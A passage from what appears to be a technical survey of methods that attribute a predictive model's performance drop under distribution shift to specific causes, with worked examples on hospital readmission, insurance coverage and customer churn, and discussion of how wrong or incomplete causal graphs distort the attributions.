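The actual change is the change in loss when all of P(Z | W) switches, and the averages use the target's distribution of W. The score resembles the R² of a regression. It is 1 if the hypothesis predicts the change correctly in every group and 0 if the hypothesis does no better than predicting no change. Suppose W is sex and the target has equal numbers of women and men.

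| | Actual change in loss | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| Men | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| Average | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Score v(s) | | 0.98 | −0.23 |

Both hypotheses reproduce the average change exactly, but B is worse than no explanation because it predicts a decline in the wrong group. The Shapley value then uses the scores of all subsets as payoffs to divide the full score of 1 among the variables. Each variable's share is therefore a proportion of the variation explained, not percentage points of lost accuracy. The method can't break down the baseline term because it needs W to form the groups.

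Partial outcome shifts need a different definition. If the hypothesised risk depended only on W and the chosen variables, it would differ from the source risk even when nothing had changed, because it would leave out the other inputs. Feng and colleagues therefore let the new risk depend on W, the chosen variables and the old risk, which already takes all the inputs into account. For example, if a hospital scheduled extra follow-up for heart-failure patients with kidney failure, the new risk would be the old risk adjusted for whether the patient has kidney failure.

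### A simulation with one true cause

Feng and colleagues tested the covariate part on a simulation in which Z1 causes Z2 and the outcome depends on Z1, Z2 and W. Only the distribution of Z1 changes between source and target. Three other methods ranked Z2 above Z1: a test for changed means, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition (a regression method from economics), and partial shifts scored by their average effect, as in Wu and colleagues. Only the score based on explained variation ranked Z1 first.

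The reason is that the partial shift in Z1 is exactly what happened, so v(Z1) = 1. The opposite hypothesis, in which Z2 changes and Z1 follows, describes a different population. But the Shapley formula then gives

share of Z1 = 1 − ½ v(Z2), share of Z2 = ½ v(Z2)

If the wrong hypothesis explains 60% of the variation, for instance, Z2 receives a share of 30%, although its mechanism has not changed. A graph-based method with the correct arrow would give Z2 zero. The method of Feng and colleagues can therefore find the right ranking without a graph, but it does not reliably give zero to variables whose mechanisms have not changed.

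In Feng and colleagues' simulation of an outcome shift, no two methods ranked the variables the same way. The coefficients of three of the five variables in Z changed, by between 0.15 and 1.2. A regression with interaction terms ranked Z2 first because its coefficient changed most, from 2 to 0.8. Feng and colleagues' method ranked Z1 first, whose coefficient changed from 0.4 to −0.4. To compare how useful the rankings were, they revised the model using only the top one, two or three variables from each. The revisions based on their own method performed best.

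### Readmission and insurance

In the first real case, Feng and colleagues trained a model on general patients to predict whether they would return to hospital within 30 days, then applied it to patients with heart failure. They used 3,750 records from each group. Accuracy fell from 70% to 53%, mainly because of covariate shift. A conventional check for changes in each variable's mean flagged nearly all the variables. The analysis of partial shifts identified only two of the 16 diagnosis codes, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission.

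Clinicians at the hospital found this plausible, because more than 80% of its heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use. Their judgment supports the result, though doctors can often find a reason for an association after seeing it. The confidence intervals were also too wide to show which of the two codes mattered more.

The other case is a neural network that predicts whether a person has public health insurance. Its accuracy fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because of outcome shift. Annual income explained much more of this shift than any other variable. Feng and colleagues suggest that the cost of living may be responsible, since the same income buys different things in the two states. If so, the change appears in income because the variable that changed is missing from the data, as education was in the Maryland example.

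### SHIFT: asking yes-or-no questions

The scores of Feng and colleagues require a lot of data, and their confidence intervals do not convert easily into tests. The usual approximations produce too many false alarms when the true value lies at the edge of its possible range. Instead of estimating scores, SHIFT, the 2025 method of Singh and colleagues, tests whether a shift has seriously harmed performance for anyone and whether a simple explanation is adequate. These tests need less data than estimating every share of the performance drop.

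The analyst chooses in advance the smallest subgroup that matters and the smallest loss of performance that matters. SHIFT then works in two stages.

1. It tests whether covariate shift has harmed any sufficiently large subgroup by more than the chosen amount, and does the same for outcome shift. One part of the data serves to search for a candidate subgroup and the rest to test it, so the search does not bias the test.
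2. If it finds such harm, it tests whether partial shifts in particular variables can account for it in every sufficiently large subgroup. The partial covariate shift for a subset s is P_target(X_s) × P_source(X_−s | X_s).

Subgroups matter because a small average drop in performance can hide a large drop in one of them. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model whose accuracy is 85% in one hospital and 83% in another. That difference may be unimportant overall but serious for one group of patients.

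In its second stage, SHIFT tests the null hypothesis that a partial shift adequately explains the performance drop, and flags the variables for which it can't reject this hypothesis. With enough data, and if the true shift is among the candidates, SHIFT will flag it at least 95% of the time at the usual significance level. But a flag means only that the data have not ruled out an explanation. Small datasets rule out few explanations, so they can leave an expert with a long list of flagged variables to investigate.

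In simulations with ten inputs and 8,000 records from each dataset, Singh and colleagues confined the shift to records with extreme values of one input. They compared SHIFT with the kernel-based tests KCI, which tests conditional independence, and MMD, which measures the distance between distributions.

| Shift in a subgroup | SHIFT | KCI | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome shift detected | 56% | 26% | 6% |
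| Covariate shift detected | 94% | 0% | 46% |

This also matters for graph-based attribution, because Budhathoki and colleagues use a kernel-based independence test to decide which mechanisms have changed. The comparison favours SHIFT, which tests for concentrated harm, while the kernel tests check for any difference. Even so, SHIFT missed the outcome shift in 44% of trials.

### A targeted update and a miscounted visit

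Singh and colleagues also applied SHIFT to insurance coverage in Nebraska and Louisiana, using larger samples than Feng and colleagues. Accuracy fell by 13.7% on average and by 19.4% in a subgroup that made up about half of the Louisiana data. They sorted the 34 inputs into five groups and found that the demographics group could explain the harm from both covariate and outcome shift.

They then updated the model only for the affected subgroup, using the demographic variables. Its AUROC in Louisiana rose from 0.692 to 0.748 (95% CI 0.728 to 0.768), compared with 0.730 (95% CI 0.710 to 0.750) after retraining for everyone with all the variables. The intervals overlap, so the advantage of the targeted update is uncertain, but this much smaller change did at least about as well. Retraining for everyone also appeared to harm some people whom the targeted update did not affect.

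The emphasis on demographics doesn't necessarily conflict with Feng and colleagues' finding about income. They had made age, sex and race baseline variables, and their method never divides an outcome shift among those, so it couldn't have attributed the shift to demographics whatever the data contained. The choice of blocks limits the possible answers here, as the choice of nodes does in a causal graph.

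The other case is a readmission model that Singh and colleagues moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients who can't pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, and by 15.4% in a subgroup with about 42% of the safety-net hospital's patients. The number of emergency department visits was the most strongly flagged variable for both covariate and outcome shift. The researchers suspected that the variable's definition had changed, and found that the two hospitals extracted the count differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, covariate shift no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup.

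This is the most convincing result of the graph-free methods, because the researchers confirmed the cause independently and fixed it. It closely resembles Butler and colleagues' invented sepsis case, in which two hospitals had different monitoring equipment. A causal graph of the recorded variables would not have included the extraction step either. It helped to notice that the same variable appeared under both kinds of shift, which raised the question of how the hospitals recorded it.

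### Subgroups from a decision tree

All these methods need outcomes from the target, except for Kulinski and colleagues' test and the input side of Wu and colleagues' matching. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need them either, because it explains a change in the model's average prediction instead of its performance. A bank could use it to find out why its model has begun to approve more loans, long before the bank knows who will repay. However, a change in predictions is not evidence of error, since the applicants may have become more creditworthy.

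ShapShift uses the splits of a decision tree as its candidates. Each split has a conditional probability, such as the proportion of employed applicants who earn less than $50,000. The tree's average prediction depends only on these probabilities, and an analyst can switch any of them to its target value without altering the others. The proportions of records in the tree's final groups would not work as candidates because they must sum to 100%, so changing one means changing others.

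For a model made of many trees, Bewley and colleagues use the single tree that leaves the least of the change unexplained. For a neural network, they grow a new tree designed to leave little unexplained. Across 250 shifts between American states and years, trees with eight final groups left an average of less than 6% of the change unexplained for every type of model they tried.

A nearly complete explanation can still be causally misleading. In the hospital example with two changes, the model's average prediction rises from 11% to 20.6%. A tree that splits on age first and a tree that splits on blood pressure first both explain this rise completely.

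| Tree | Share of the first split | Share of the later splits |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then blood pressure | Age: 5.7 points | Blood pressure given age: 3.9 points |
| Blood pressure, then age | Blood pressure: 6.5 points | Age given blood pressure: 3.1 points |

The tree that follows the causal order gives the same shares as the graph-based method. The other tree makes blood pressure the main cause. ShapShift chooses trees by how much they explain, a criterion that doesn't favor the causal order.

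Bewley and colleagues recognise this limit. They describe a decision tree as a kind of causal graph for its own predictions and say that explaining why the data changed would require a causal model of the domain. In one of their examples, the share of cases that a breast cancer model predicts to be malignant falls by 25.3 percentage points after January 1989. ShapShift attributes this largely to an increase in cases with two or fewer normal nucleoli, which are structures in the cell nucleus. Someone who knows the clinic would have to determine whether the patients or the testing practice had changed.

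### Partial shifts as small causal hypotheses

A partial covariate shift, P_target(X_s) × P_source(X_−s | X_s), has the form of a hybrid distribution for a two-node graph. An arrow runs from the chosen variables to the rest, and only the mechanism of the chosen variables has changed. Feng and colleagues likewise hypothesise that the other variables are downstream of the chosen ones. These methods therefore replace one assumed graph with many small ones that they score or test. The 31 non-baseline variables in the insurance study have about 2.1 billion subsets, so Feng and colleagues score only a sample of them.

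The small graphs are also less expressive than a full one. Under Perry and colleagues' rule for reading changed distributions off a graph, a partial shift is exactly right if the subset contains every variable whose mechanism changed and all the parents of those variables. If the subset leaves out a parent, the partial shift is generally wrong.

Suppose the second hospital differs from the first only in that 50% of its older patients have low blood pressure, instead of 30%. A partial shift in blood pressure alone doesn't fit this change exactly, because it implies that 53% of patients are older, when the actual figure is still 50%. Only the subset with both age and blood pressure fits exactly, and it would fit equally well if the age mix had also changed. The subset that fits best therefore doesn't show which of its variables changed. Making age a baseline variable, as Feng and colleagues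 would, solves the problem here, but only because the analyst already knows that age comes before blood pressure.

An imperfect hypothesis can still be useful. The partial shift in blood pressure predicts a death rate of 13.75%, close to the actual 14%, and blood pressure is the right variable to investigate. If SHIFT rejects every candidate it tries, the analyst knows that none of these simple shifts explains the harm. The Shapley formula, by contrast, assigns a share to every mechanism in an assumed graph even if the graph is wrong.

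## What happens when the graph is wrong or unknown

The causal graph determines which distributions are candidates for explaining the performance drop, so an analyst who draws the wrong graph divides the drop among the wrong distributions. Some errors are harmless and others show up in the totals, but a reversed arrow can completely change the attribution without showing up anywhere.

### One reversed arrow

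In the earlier example from Zhang and colleagues, disease severity, Y, causes a symptom, X. X equals Y plus noise, and Y and the noise each have a variance of 1. Between source and target, the mean of Y moves from 0 to 2 and nothing else changes. The model predicts severity as f(x) = 0.8x.

The model's error is Y − 0.8X, which equals 0.2Y minus 0.8 times the noise. If Y has mean μ, the average squared error is therefore

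0.04 × (1 + μ²) + 0.64

This gives 0.68 in the source and 0.84 in the target, a rise of 0.16. Under the correct graph, the candidates are P(Y) and P(X | Y). Only P(Y) has changed, so it receives the whole 0.16.

If an analyst instead draws the arrow from X to Y, the candidates are P(X) and P(Y | X), and both have changed. The mean of X rose from 0 to 2. The average severity of patients with symptom x rose from x/2 in the source to x/2 + 1 in the target, because a patient with a given symptom is likely to be sicker if the whole population is sicker.

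| Factors switched to target | Average squared error | Change from source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0 |
| P(X) | 1.04 | +0.36 |
| P(Y \| X) | 1.68 | +1.00 |
| Both | 0.84 | +0.16 |

The Shapley values are

share of P(X) = ½ × [0.36 + (0.16 − 1.00)] = −0.24

share of P(Y | X) = ½ × [1.00 + (0.16 − 0.36)] = +0.40

These also sum to 0.16, so checking that the shares add up to the observed rise does not reveal the error. The analyst would conclude that the new symptoms made prediction easier, but that a change in the relationship between symptoms and severity made it much harder. Both distributions changed only because the patients are sicker.

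For a model that predicts φx, the reversed graph gives

share of P(X) = μ² × (φ − ½) × (φ − 1)

share of P(Y | X) = ½ μ² × (1 − φ)

where μ is the mean of Y in the target. P(X) receives a negative share if φ is between ½ and 1, nothing if φ is exactly ½, and a positive share below that. Two models on the same data can therefore lead the analyst to opposite conclusions about P(X), although the same single mechanism has changed for both.

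Updating the model makes sense under either graph, and the best predictor in the target, x/2 + 1, lowers the average error from 0.84 to 0.5. But an analyst with the correct graph knows that P(X | Y) is unchanged, so the hospital can reweight its old records by severity and needs only to know how common each severity now is. With the reversed graph, it would collect new pairs of symptoms and severities, and might search for a change in treatment or measurement that never happened.

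Zhang and colleagues tried the opposite reversal on simulated data in which X caused Y and only P(Y | X) changed. P(X) received a share of zero under the correct graph, but both P(Y) and P(X | Y) received non-zero shares under the reversed one. They conclude that such an attribution may still be meaningful but is less succinct. That conclusion seems too mild for the example above, where one change becomes two shares with opposite signs and the larger is two and a half times the total.

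### Candidate sets that are not factorisations

The reversed graph gives the right total because P(X) × P(Y | X) is a valid factorisation of the joint distribution. Two other candidate sets, the marginal of every variable and the distribution of every variable given all the others, are not valid factorisations, so switching every distribution in either set may not reproduce the target.

The hospital example shows how far off the result can be. Suppose again that the hospitals differ only in age, with older patients making up 80% of the second hospital's patients and 50% of the first's. The risk of death given age and blood pressure is unchanged, so we can leave it out and use only candidates for the two inputs. The table shows the results of reweighting the first hospital's records by the ratios for every candidate in a set, rescaling the weights where necessary.

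| Candidates, all switched | Older patients | Low blood pressure | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal of each input | 81% | 33% | 0.043 |
| Each input given the other | 79% | 20% | 0.023 |
| Mechanisms | 80% | 26% | 0.032 |
| Second hospital | 80% | 26% | 0.032 |

Using the marginals counts part of the change twice. Adding older patients already makes low blood pressure more common, and the weights for blood pressure then make it more common still. In the second row, the weights change the age mix among patients with the same blood pressure, but low blood pressure stays as common as before. Here an analyst could at least notice that the total is wrong.

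Zhang and colleagues tested both sets on their five-variable data, where the attribute G is not an input to the model. They changed P(Y | G) in three of four settings, and in two of those they also changed another mechanism. In the other setting they changed only P(X3 | G, Y). Attribution to the marginals was not meaningful and gave large shares to P(X3).

The design of the data explains much of this. G is 1 in half of the records, and Y differs from G with a fixed probability, so Y is also 1 in half of the records, whatever that probability is. Changing P(Y | G) therefore changes neither P(Y) nor P(X1), since X1 depends only on Y. Changing P(Y | G) alone changes only the marginals P(X2) and P(X3), and the model relies mostly on X3.

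The second set, which conditions each variable on the other four, gave noisy results, particularly when two mechanisms had changed. The right variable still usually received the largest share. Zhang and colleagues misleadingly describe this set as a fully connected graph. A fully connected graph without cycles would give chain-rule factors and the correct total. Their test therefore doesn't show how well attribution works with a graph that has the variables in the right order but too many arrows.

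A heuristic based on SHAP was also tested. It first uses an independence test to find which distributions have changed. It then calculates the average absolute SHAP value of each affected input over the target records and rescales these values to sum to the performance drop, so the total is correct even when the individual shares are wrong. The heuristic failed completely because Y is not an input, so it cannot assign a share to the mechanism that produces Y. That mechanism, P(Y | G), was the main cause of the drop in the three settings where it changed.

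On the coloured digits, they compared the correct graph only with the set of marginals, which again gave no meaningful attribution. P(colour) never received a share, even for the network that relied on colour. Because the labels are balanced, half of the digits have each colour no matter how closely colour follows the label. P(colour) therefore stays the same even when the network's accuracy drops sharply.

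### Missing and extra arrows

Comparing the total with the observed drop tests the factorisation. Any graph in the same Markov equivalence class as the true one passes, because it gives a valid factorisation of both datasets. A graph that omits an arrow generally fails. For example, without the arrow from age to blood pressure, the candidates for the two inputs are their marginals, and the total is 0.043 instead of 0.032. With real data, however, an analyst may mistake such a gap for estimation error.

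An extra arrow, by contrast, does little harm if it follows the causal order, because it only adds an unnecessary condition to a mechanism.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) found the same asymmetry in a related problem, attributing a model's output to features along causal paths. The researchers removed, added or reversed 25%, 50% or 75% of a graph's arrows. Removing or reversing arrows made the attributions substantially worse, while adding false ones made almost no difference. On simulated gene data, the location of the errors also mattered. Corrupting the part of the graph that contained only housekeeping genes did not make the method worse at finding the causes of interest, which were other genes.

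An analyst who is unsure whether an arrow exists should usually include it if its direction is clear. Working out an arrow's direction deserves more effort than working out whether it exists.

### Learning the graph from the shift

Zhang and colleagues say that an analyst can't in general solve the problem by first learning the arrows' directions from observational data. That is true of a single dataset, but attribution always involves two, and the difference between them carries information about those directions.

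Perry and colleagues choose the graph with the fewest changed factors. This gives the right answer in the severity example, where P(Y) × P(X | Y) has one changed factor and P(X) × P(Y | X) has two.

The same data could also have come from a system in which X causes Y and both mechanisms changed, but only if the two changes happened to match. If the mean of X rose by 2, the average severity for a given symptom would have to rise by exactly 1.

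For larger graphs, Perry and colleagues derive how many datasets are enough. Let M be the number of graphs in the equivalence class and n the number of datasets. If every mechanism differs between any two datasets with the same probability ρ, the probability that the true graph alone has the fewest changes is at least

1 − M × [1 − ρ(1 − ρ)]^⌊n/2⌋

where ⌊n/2⌋ is half the number of datasets, rounded down. The product ρ(1 − ρ) is largest when ρ is one half, so the method learns fastest when mechanisms change neither rarely nor almost always. The five-variable graph has 13 graphs in its class. To guarantee 95%, the formula requires 40 datasets if ρ is one half and 118 if it is 0.1 or 0.9.

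With two datasets, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. The bound is loose, so fewer datasets than it requires will often be enough. Still, a hospital that compares itself with one other hospital should not expect to recover a whole graph, though a group of 40 hospitals might.

The result also depends on several conditions:

- The graph is the same in all datasets, and the mechanisms change independently of one another.
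- Any hidden common cause has a constant value within each dataset. A hospital's budget could meet this condition, but a patient's frailty could not.
- The analyst starts from the correct equivalence class and can reliably detect changed distributions.

In simulations with six variables and perfect tests, Perry and colleagues' method recovered the whole graph once there were enough datasets. The PC algorithm, applied to the pooled data with a label for the dataset, recovered only the equivalence class. Across many datasets, almost every mechanism changes somewhere, so the changes in the pooled data are no longer sparse. Perry and colleagues therefore compare the datasets in pairs. With estimated tests, one that assumes linear relationships did noticeably worse than more flexible ones. In their study of 11 proteins, they suggest that the arrows that disagreed with the accepted network belong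 to feedback loops, which a graph without cycles cannot represent.

Learning a graph is difficult even under laboratory conditions. Causal Chambers are physical devices built for testing causal methods, so their true graphs are known. In *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026), a graph learned from fault-free chamber data differed substantially from the true one. The paper's method for locating faults became markedly less accurate as the number of wrong arrows grew.

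### Causes that nobody recorded

A hidden common cause is harder to deal with than a wrong arrow, because every graph of the recorded variables alone may be wrong. Several methods use shifts to detect such causes, and again they work best if little else changes. Kivva, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments*, study a treatment and an outcome that share a hidden cause. They show how to estimate the treatment's effect from several environments if only one parameter of the system varies between them. They also prove that the data no longer determine the effect if the noise distributions of both the hidden cause and the treatment vary.

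Rahman and colleagues ask which mechanisms must have changed, given a graph that marks where hidden common causes may exist. For each variable, they train two neural-network models of the system, one for each dataset. Both models must use the same mechanism for that variable, but their other mechanisms may differ. If no such pair of models can reproduce both datasets, the variable's mechanism must have changed; otherwise, it may or may not have changed.

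In simulations with six recorded variables, four hidden variables and three changed mechanisms, the method ranked all three changed mechanisms at the top in 99% of cases. This fell to 84% when the hidden causes had stronger effects.

They also tested the method with a corrupted graph on the datasets with strong hidden causes. The best competing method scored 65% on these datasets.

| Graph supplied | All three causes ranked at the top |
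|---|---|
| Correct graph, two separate runs | 88% and 84% |
| 50% extra arrows and hidden causes | 84% |
| Half of the hidden causes removed | 87% |
| Half of the arrows and hidden causes removed | 76% |

Only the last reduction was statistically significant, so omissions were again more harmful than additions. But extra connections also cause problems when they stand for hidden causes. Rahman and colleagues prove that adding connections never rules out an explanation and may admit new ones. In one example with three variables, two mechanisms have changed. A graph with too few connections implies that all three changed, while under a graph with too many, a change in only one could explain the whole shift. An analyst who allows for hidden causes everywhere will rarely blame a mechanism that hasn't changed, but may be unable to reach any conclusion.

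Allowing for hidden causes can also make the method slightly worse when there are none. On the light-tunnel version of the Causal Chambers, when the cause was recorded, the method identified it in 88% of 52 cases, against 100% for the best competing method. When the researchers hid the true cause, each method had to find all the variables that cause directly affected. The new method scored 87% and the best of the others 73%. These tests only cover finding which mechanisms changed, and an analyst would still have to divide a performance drop among them.

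Selection creates a different pattern. A hospital's records cover only the patients it admitted, so a change in the admission rule can alter the relationships among variables that existed before admission. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* shows how to tell this apart from a hidden common cause. A change in a hidden cause normally affects only the observed mechanisms of the variables it influences directly. A change in selection affects the observed mechanisms of every variable on which selection depends, together with all their ancestors. The paper's algorithm, STRUBI, finds groups of variables that tend to shift together and calculates

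coverage = variables in the group / variables in the group and all their ancestors

A coverage close to 1 suggests selection. To test STRUBI, the researchers removed the protein PKC from the 11-protein data, making it a hidden cause. STRUBI correctly detected a hidden cause and found three of the four proteins that PKC directly affects and two that it affects indirectly. When the researchers instead kept only cells with high PKC levels and then removed PKC from the data, STRUBI correctly detected selection and found six of PKC's eight ancestors.

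The rule is less reliable in small graphs. STRUBI reports selection if coverage is at least 0.6. Suppose that unrecorded frailty affects blood pressure and death in the hospital example. Those two variables would shift together, and their only other ancestor is age, so the coverage would be 2/3 and the algorithm would mistake frailty for selection. The algorithm also needs many datasets to establish which variables shift together. The simulations used twice as many datasets as variables, up to 26 datasets for 13 variables.

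*Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (2026) notes that methods for detecting hidden common causes typically require explicit distribution shifts or additional experimental data, and proposes a test that uses a single dataset. An analyst could use such a test to learn that a graph is incomplete before starting attribution.

### Graphs from engineering records

Software computes some of the variables in a deployed system, and programmers have already written down how. *Dataflow graphs as complete causal graphs* (Paleyes, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to flow-based programming, in which a program consists of components connected by explicit streams of data. If a component computes one quantity from another, the input is a cause of the output, so the program's diagram is also a causal graph. *Causal fault localisation in dataflow systems* (Paleyes, 2023) uses such graphs with three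 dataflow engines to detect software bugs and shifts in the data.

A diagram of the software may still be an incomplete causal graph of the measurements. Rahman and colleagues compared methods for finding the faulty service in two online shops built for testing, with 125 faults in each. The table shows how often each method ranked the faulty service first.

| Method | Graph used | Sock Shop | Online Boutique |
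|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCA | True call graph | 65% | 52% |
| RCG | True call graph | 54% | 71% |
| NSigma | None | 75% | 70% |
| BARO | None | 74% | 62% |
| RCD | None | 38% | 49% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Assumed graph with a hidden common cause | 88% | 78% |

Access to the true call graph, which records which services call which, gave no consistent advantage. This may be because services also share resources, such as a server's memory, that a call graph does not list. Rahman and colleagues' method allowed for one hidden cause affecting all the services.

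*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* proposes a graph that covers both the software and the world outside it. Its example is a company that predicts which customers are about to leave and sends them promotions. The graph has three kinds of view. The system view shows only the outputs of the main subsystems, such as features, predictions and decisions. A subsystem view shows the steps inside one subsystem, along with operating conditions such as the model version or the age of the data. The environment view shows quantities in the world, such as how active customers are, which the company's records measure only indirectly.

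An engineer would run an attribution method, such as that of Budhathoki and colleagues, on one view after another. Suppose the promotion rankings shift and the method attributes the largest share of the change to the activity features. The engineer then runs it on the data pipeline view. If the largest share there falls on parsing errors, the engineer can stop. If it falls on the raw activity counts where data enter the pipeline, either the system has lost records or customers have become less active, and the engineer turns to the environment view. A large share for service quality would point to an external cause. If the share falls on activity itself, the map can't show whether records were lost or customers became less active.

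This is a proposal without experiments. It needs records that trace individual observations from the first data source to the final decision, but current tools often track only tables or columns. Someone also has to draw the environment view using what they know about the customers, so the hardest part of the graph still depends on human judgement.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, by the same four researchers, tests a narrower approach that only separates changes in the population from software faults. In a small experiment on a model of customer departures, the researchers increased the proportion of less active customers in one scenario and, in another, simulated a failed database join that set the recorded activity of half the customers to zero. The distinction matters because both changes reduce recorded activity, but only the first makes departures more common.

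They then estimated the model's F1 score without the new labels. Reweighting assumes the population has changed. Optimal transport, which matches new records to old ones and copies the old labels, assumes the features have changed but the outcomes have not. The table gives the average error of the estimated F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
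|---|---|---|---|
| Customer behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

A wrong assumption about which mechanism changed can be worse than making no adjustment, as with the reversed arrow. When both mechanisms changed, both methods did worse than assuming that performance had stayed the same.

The proposed method uses engineering records to tell the two apart. A log may record how many joins failed or how old a stored table was. The method reproduces the fault in older data with known labels, then reweights those data using only variables that the fault did not affect. Running the model on the reweighted data gives an estimate of the model's current performance. Repeating this with one fault left out shows how much repairing that fault would help.

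The researchers tested six types of fault on 12 benchmark datasets and three time-ordered datasets. For faults that caused missing data, the average errors in the estimated F1 score, in points out of 100, were as follows.

| Estimate | 12 benchmark datasets | Customer departures |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | 4.8 | 11.2 |
| Reweighting on all recorded features | 4.0 | 9.9 |
| Reproducing only the population change | 3.8 | 9.5 |
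| Reproducing only the fault | 4.0 | 10.2 |
| Reproducing both | 2.6 | 6.8 |

Reproducing both usually gave the smallest error, though assuming no change did better for F1 on a loan-default dataset with missing data. Taking the population change into account reduced the average error in estimates of how much a repair would help, for every combination of dataset, fault type and metric in the study.

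In these tests, the method's input specified which faults had occurred. Another test had four simultaneous faults, and the input specified only some of them. The errors grew as fewer faults were specified, but with at least one specified, the method's estimates of current performance were better than those from ordinary reweighting for every dataset and metric.

A simulated 12-week deployment shows how an engineer could use the results. The model predicted which customers would leave, and the true labels arrived after 37 days. The researchers introduced five faults. In week 6, a join failed for many customers, but repairing it would have barely improved the model. Correcting a faulty payment category would have helped most. In week 9, the most helpful repair was correcting a change in currency units, but without the adjustment for population change, the method estimated that this repair would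 do slight harm.

In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply, and the method did not detect the drop. The drop would have occurred even without the simulated faults, and it coincided with the departure rate nearly doubling from the previous week. The researchers did not establish its cause. The method assumes that customers with the same values of the variables used for reweighting still have the same features and outcomes on average. Engineering records cannot confirm that assumption, and the labels that could have tested it would not be available for more than a month.

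## Whether the remaining computation is feasible and accurate

Once a graph has reduced the candidate shifts to one per variable, an analyst still has to fit models, evaluate coalitions and find enough data for the estimates. The number of models grows in proportion to the number of mechanisms, while the number of coalitions doubles with each added mechanism. The amount of data needed depends mainly on how much the source and target distributions differ.

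### Models and coalitions

The reweighting method of Zhang and colleagues needs at most two classifiers per mechanism, and often fewer because mechanisms can share them. In the five-variable example, a classifier that takes G and Y as input is used for the mechanisms of Y, X2 and X3, so the method needs six classifiers instead of ten.

Every coalition uses the same classifiers, so each additional coalition requires only multiplications. With 10,000 records, the 1,048,576 coalitions of 20 mechanisms take about ten billion multiplications, or roughly ten seconds at a billion per second. With 34 mechanisms, the size of the graph on which Zhou and colleagues timed the 2021 method, the calculation would take about two days.

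Other methods require more computation per coalition. Feng and colleagues fit new models for every subset of variables they score, so scoring even a few thousand subsets takes a lot of computation.

### Sampling orders or subsets

An analyst can avoid the full Shapley sum by averaging each mechanism's effect over a random sample of orders. One order of 20 mechanisms passes through 19 hybrids, so 1,000 orders need at most 19,000 payoffs instead of about a million. The estimated shares still sum to the total because the effects do so in every order.

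The error depends on how much a mechanism's effect varies between orders, so adding mechanisms does not by itself require more orders. In the earlier intensive care example, switching the age mix raises the admission rate by 1.8 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on what has already changed. The average is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.3. The standard error would be 0.13 points with 100 random orders and 0.013 with 10,000.

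Feng and colleagues sample subsets instead. They always include the empty set and the full set, and draw the others with probabilities based on the Shapley weights. They then fit a regression in which a subset's score is approximately the sum of its members' shares. The fitted coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

The confidence intervals account for two sources of error, the limited number of records and the limited number of subsets. If the number of subsets grows at least in proportion to the number of records, the error from sampling subsets will not exceed the error in the scores from the limited number of records. If the two errors were independent and equally large, the interval would be 41% wider than if every subset were scored. With four times as many subsets, it would be only 12% wider.

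In simulations, their 90% intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time as the samples grew, while intervals from simpler estimates did not. The simulations tested the intervals for the three-term split and for the scores of single variables, but not those for the Shapley values.

### Why products of weights become unstable

Sampling orders reduces computing time, but it can't correct errors in the payoffs. With reweighting, a few records with large weights may determine a payoff almost alone. A common rule of thumb converts weighted records into an equivalent number of equally weighted ones:

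effective records = number of records / average squared weight

The weights are scaled to average one. In the hospital example with two changes, 1,000 source records have an effective sample size of about 735 when only the age mix changes and 624 when the blood-pressure mechanism changes as well.

The loss compounds as more mechanisms change. If 20 mechanisms have each changed as much as the age mix and their weights are independent, the average squared weight overall is the product of the 20 individual averages.

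| Mechanisms switched | Average squared weight | Effective records out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 7,353 |
| 5 | 4.65 | 2,149 |
| 10 | 21.6 | 462 |
| 20 | 469 | 21 |

Zhang and colleagues point out that the reweighted records can come from either dataset. If they came from the target dataset whenever most mechanisms have switched, we would multiply at most ten weights here instead of 20. But this requires overlap in both directions, and the target dataset is often the smaller one.

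Errors in the weights are a separate problem. Each mechanism's weight enters half of all coalitions, so a badly fitted classifier affects all of those coalitions in a similar way, and evaluating more of them doesn't average the error out. These errors can give even an unchanged mechanism a share of the attribution. Zhang and colleagues sketch a worst-case bound on this false share, which is proportional to the error in the mechanism's own weight and grows exponentially with the number of other changed mechanisms. The bound overstates the systematic error, because the product of the other mechanisms' exact weights still averages one, but the random variation can grow exponentially.

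### Target cases outside the source's range

An analyst can use the weights to detect that some target cases have no counterpart in the source. In the earlier example, where only the second hospital treats patients aged 85 or over, the weights are one third for patients under 65 and one for those aged 65 to 84. They average one half over the source records instead of one, which shows that half of the target is missing from the source.

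If the analyst ignores the warning, the estimated loss with the second hospital's inputs and the first hospital's outcomes is 0.035. This is lower than the source's 0.055 because the missing patients count as if the model made no errors on them. Rescaling the weights to average one gives 0.070, which assumes that the missing patients have the same average loss as the others. The Shapley formula assigns 68% of the total rise of 0.0925 to outcome shift without rescaling and 49% with it, and the data aren't enough to determine which is closer to the truth.

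A regression fitted to the source data can make predictions for patients over 85 only by extending a trend from younger patients. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* advises against this unless there is a credible model of the trend. Feng and colleagues suggest restricting the comparison to cases that occur in both datasets, as DISDE does.

Near-violations are also a problem because the confidence intervals in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* assume that no record's values make it nearly certain which dataset the record came from. If every record's probability of coming from the target dataset is between 5% and 95%, and the datasets are the same size, no weight can exceed 19.

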